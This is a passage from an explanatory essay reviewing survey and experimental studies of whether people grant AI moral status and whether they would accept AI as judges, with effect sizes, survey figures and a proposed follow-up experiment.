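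Humanlike biology also raised the consciousness ratings and the number of aliens saved. Mazor and colleagues conclude in their abstract that beliefs about consciousness partly explain why such biology matters morally, but they found no evidence for this in a preregistered experiment designed to test it. Some people may value creatures more if they are made of the same material as us. The researchers suggest that this preference could set a hard limit on the moral status people will grant to AI.

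### Describing an AI as autonomous or as sentient

The experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* varied the description of a machine. All 2,702 participants read about Corion, an invented artificial assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing maths. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

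The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The last two varied both, which gave four versions of Corion. The fourth was the largest, with 1,451 people. Its published test statistics (*F*) convert roughly into standard deviations with

effect ≈ 2 × √(*F* ÷ number of people).

The effect of sentience on how people thought AI should be treated is 2 × √(27.98 ÷ 1,451) ≈ 0.28. The same formula gives the other effects in the table.

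| What people rated | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| How much mind Corion has | 0.71 | 1.96 |
| Whether robots and AIs deserve good treatment | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Whether fairness applies to them | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| How harmful AI is | 0.11 | none reliable |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | none reliable | none reliable |

The researchers emphasise that sentience had larger effects than autonomy, but this is much clearer for perceived mind than for moral concern. In the fourth experiment, describing AI as sentient and describing it as autonomous raised moral concern by similar amounts. In the third, sentience had the larger effect on how people thought AI should be treated (0.41 against 0.22), but in the first two, autonomy alone had a larger effect (0.44) than sentience alone (0.24).

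Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived mind much more than describing it as autonomous did, but it did not raise moral concern much more. A machine that makes its own choices seems to gain some moral standing even if people don't think it feels much. Describing Corion as both autonomous and sentient added little to the effect of either description alone. Moral concern changed only modestly in every version, probably in part because participants rated Corion's mind but then answered the moral concern questions about robots and AIs in general.

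Autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals, made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where participants weren't told whether the AI, Corion, was autonomous and mostly guessed. They rated the sentient Corion about 37 points out of 100 higher on autonomy than the one without feelings. When the researchers specified autonomy separately, sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. People therefore seem to fear autonomy in AI more than sentience.

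This is a problem for AI judges, because courts value judges who decide independently, but independence in a machine may look like a threat. Corion's habit of abandoning its work to read about the wind would also be a fault in a human judge. However, no one in these experiments evaluated Corion as a judge.

### Does a judge need to feel?

Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI would need subjective experience to do each of 13 tasks as well as a skilled human. One task was to act as a judge and make fair decisions about criminal sentences. About 417 members of the public and 283 AI researchers answered for each task. The table gives the shares who thought the task required subjective experience.

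| Task | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Give people emotional support as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Decide fair sentences as a judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a book that captures the human condition | 56% | 34% |
| Teach, including giving grades and feedback | 38% | 23% |
| Develop an important new scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

Most of the public thinks a fair judge must be able to experience things, and many fewer think so of a teacher who gives grades. This is direct evidence that people accept the first step of the folk argument, that judging a person well takes a special faculty. The question was about ability, though, not about whether a machine without feelings should judge people.

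The second step, that machines can never gain the faculty, has much less support. Only about a quarter of the public put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience above 70%. Even if all of those people were among the 61% who think a fair judge needs experience, that leaves at least

61 − 25 = 36%

of the public who think a judge needs experience but are not confident that machines will never have it. Their objection is to machines as they are now. Giger and colleagues' Portuguese volunteers leaned towards agreeing that robots will never have consciousness, but they rated a flat "never", and giving a percentage may make it easier to express doubt.

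### Does one belief explain both attitudes?

People's attitudes to AI judges and to AI's moral status may not both come from a belief about whether machines can feel. The public and the AI researchers didn't differ significantly in their median forecasts for AI with subjective experience or in their support for protecting its welfare. But 61% of the public thought that a fair judge must have subjective experience, compared with 33% of the researchers.

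The two groups therefore have similar views on whether machines will feel and what that would entitle them to, but disagree on whether judging requires feeling. The disagreement may come from what researchers know about AI or from what they think judges do. Either way, a belief about machine feelings alone doesn't explain both attitudes. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, so they may not be typical.

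The two attitudes can combine in four ways.

| | Accepts AI as a judge | Refuses AI as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI can have moral status | An AI that feels may judge us, and we owe it decent treatment | We may owe AI decent treatment, as we do a dog, but it shouldn't judge us |
| Thinks AI can't have moral status | AI is a tool, and a good enough tool may judge | A thing that can't feel has no claims on us and no business judging us |

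The folk theory predicts that someone who is sure machines can't feel will refuse AI both roles. On average, Bigman and Gray's participants didn't want machines to decide on parole, and Ladak and Caviola's saw little consciousness in even the most advanced AI, which fits this prediction. But the two studies had different participants, so they don't show that the same individuals hold both views.

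Fairly good evidence from outside the courts suggests that people can accept an AI judge while denying it moral status. Most people who compared HealthComp with the doctor chose the machine once they saw its better record, although participants in the earlier studies rated such machines near the minimum on feeling. A third of the public and 61% of AI researchers think an AI could decide sentences fairly without subjective experience, though this doesn't mean they want one in court.

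The view that AI deserves protection but shouldn't judge is probably common, though the evidence is indirect. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 48% of the public agreed that an AI with subjective experience should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, fewer than 10% of Americans would let AI make the final decision on parole without human supervision. If both figures described the same people, at least

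48 + 90 − 100 = 38%

would protect an AI that feels but not let today's AI decide on parole alone. The calculation has a weakness, because the 48% were thinking of a hypothetical AI that feels and the Rutgers respondents of AI as it exists. Some of them might accept a parole judge that could feel.

There is least evidence for public acceptance of AI in both roles. The Swiss students who found an AI judge more acceptable when it could empathise may have been moving towards this view, but nobody asked them whether an empathic AI would have interests of its own. The public seems willing to treat an AI that feels as a responsible agent, but less willing to give it the independence that a judge needs alongside accountability. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, 77% thought such a system should be accountable for its actions, while only 33% thought it should be free to act outside other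 people's control.

This combination would also have a drawback that its supporters may not expect. If judging requires feeling, and a being that feels has moral status, then the only machine fit to be a judge would be one that its court could mistreat, for example by making it hear cases without a break or deleting it when a newer model came out. Many people oppose building such a machine. In the AIMS survey of late 2024, 66% of the representative sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues found only 31% in favour of a government ban, with 41% against and others undecided, so the figure depends heavily on the wording and the answer options.

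### Asking the same people both questions

Researchers don't seem to have asked the same people both whether they would accept an AI judge and whether they would grant AI moral status. Dreksler and colleagues came closest. They asked whether judging requires subjective experience and how society should treat an AI that has it, but not whether respondents would accept an AI judge, and they reported the answers separately. Once their data are public, other researchers could at least check whether people who think judging requires subjective experience are also more willing to protect AIs that have it.

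A better test would turn Corion into a bail judge. Participants would read that it is autonomous, sentient, both or neither, with its accuracy, owner and legal responsibility the same in every version. They would then rate whether it should decide bail and how wrong it would be to overwork it or delete it, in random order. If the descriptions affected each rating by a quarter of a standard deviation, as they did for the treatment of AI in general, the usual rule of thumb gives

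16 ÷ 0.25² = 256

people with each description and 256 without it, or about 512 in total. Testing whether the two descriptions affect each other would take many more.

If a single belief about feeling drives both attitudes, describing Corion as sentient should raise both ratings, and the people who become more willing to protect it should also become more willing to let it judge. If the description raised only the moral ratings, then people who refuse AI judges probably object to something other than a lack of feeling. It might even make Corion less acceptable as a judge, since people may worry that a judge with feelings would act on them.
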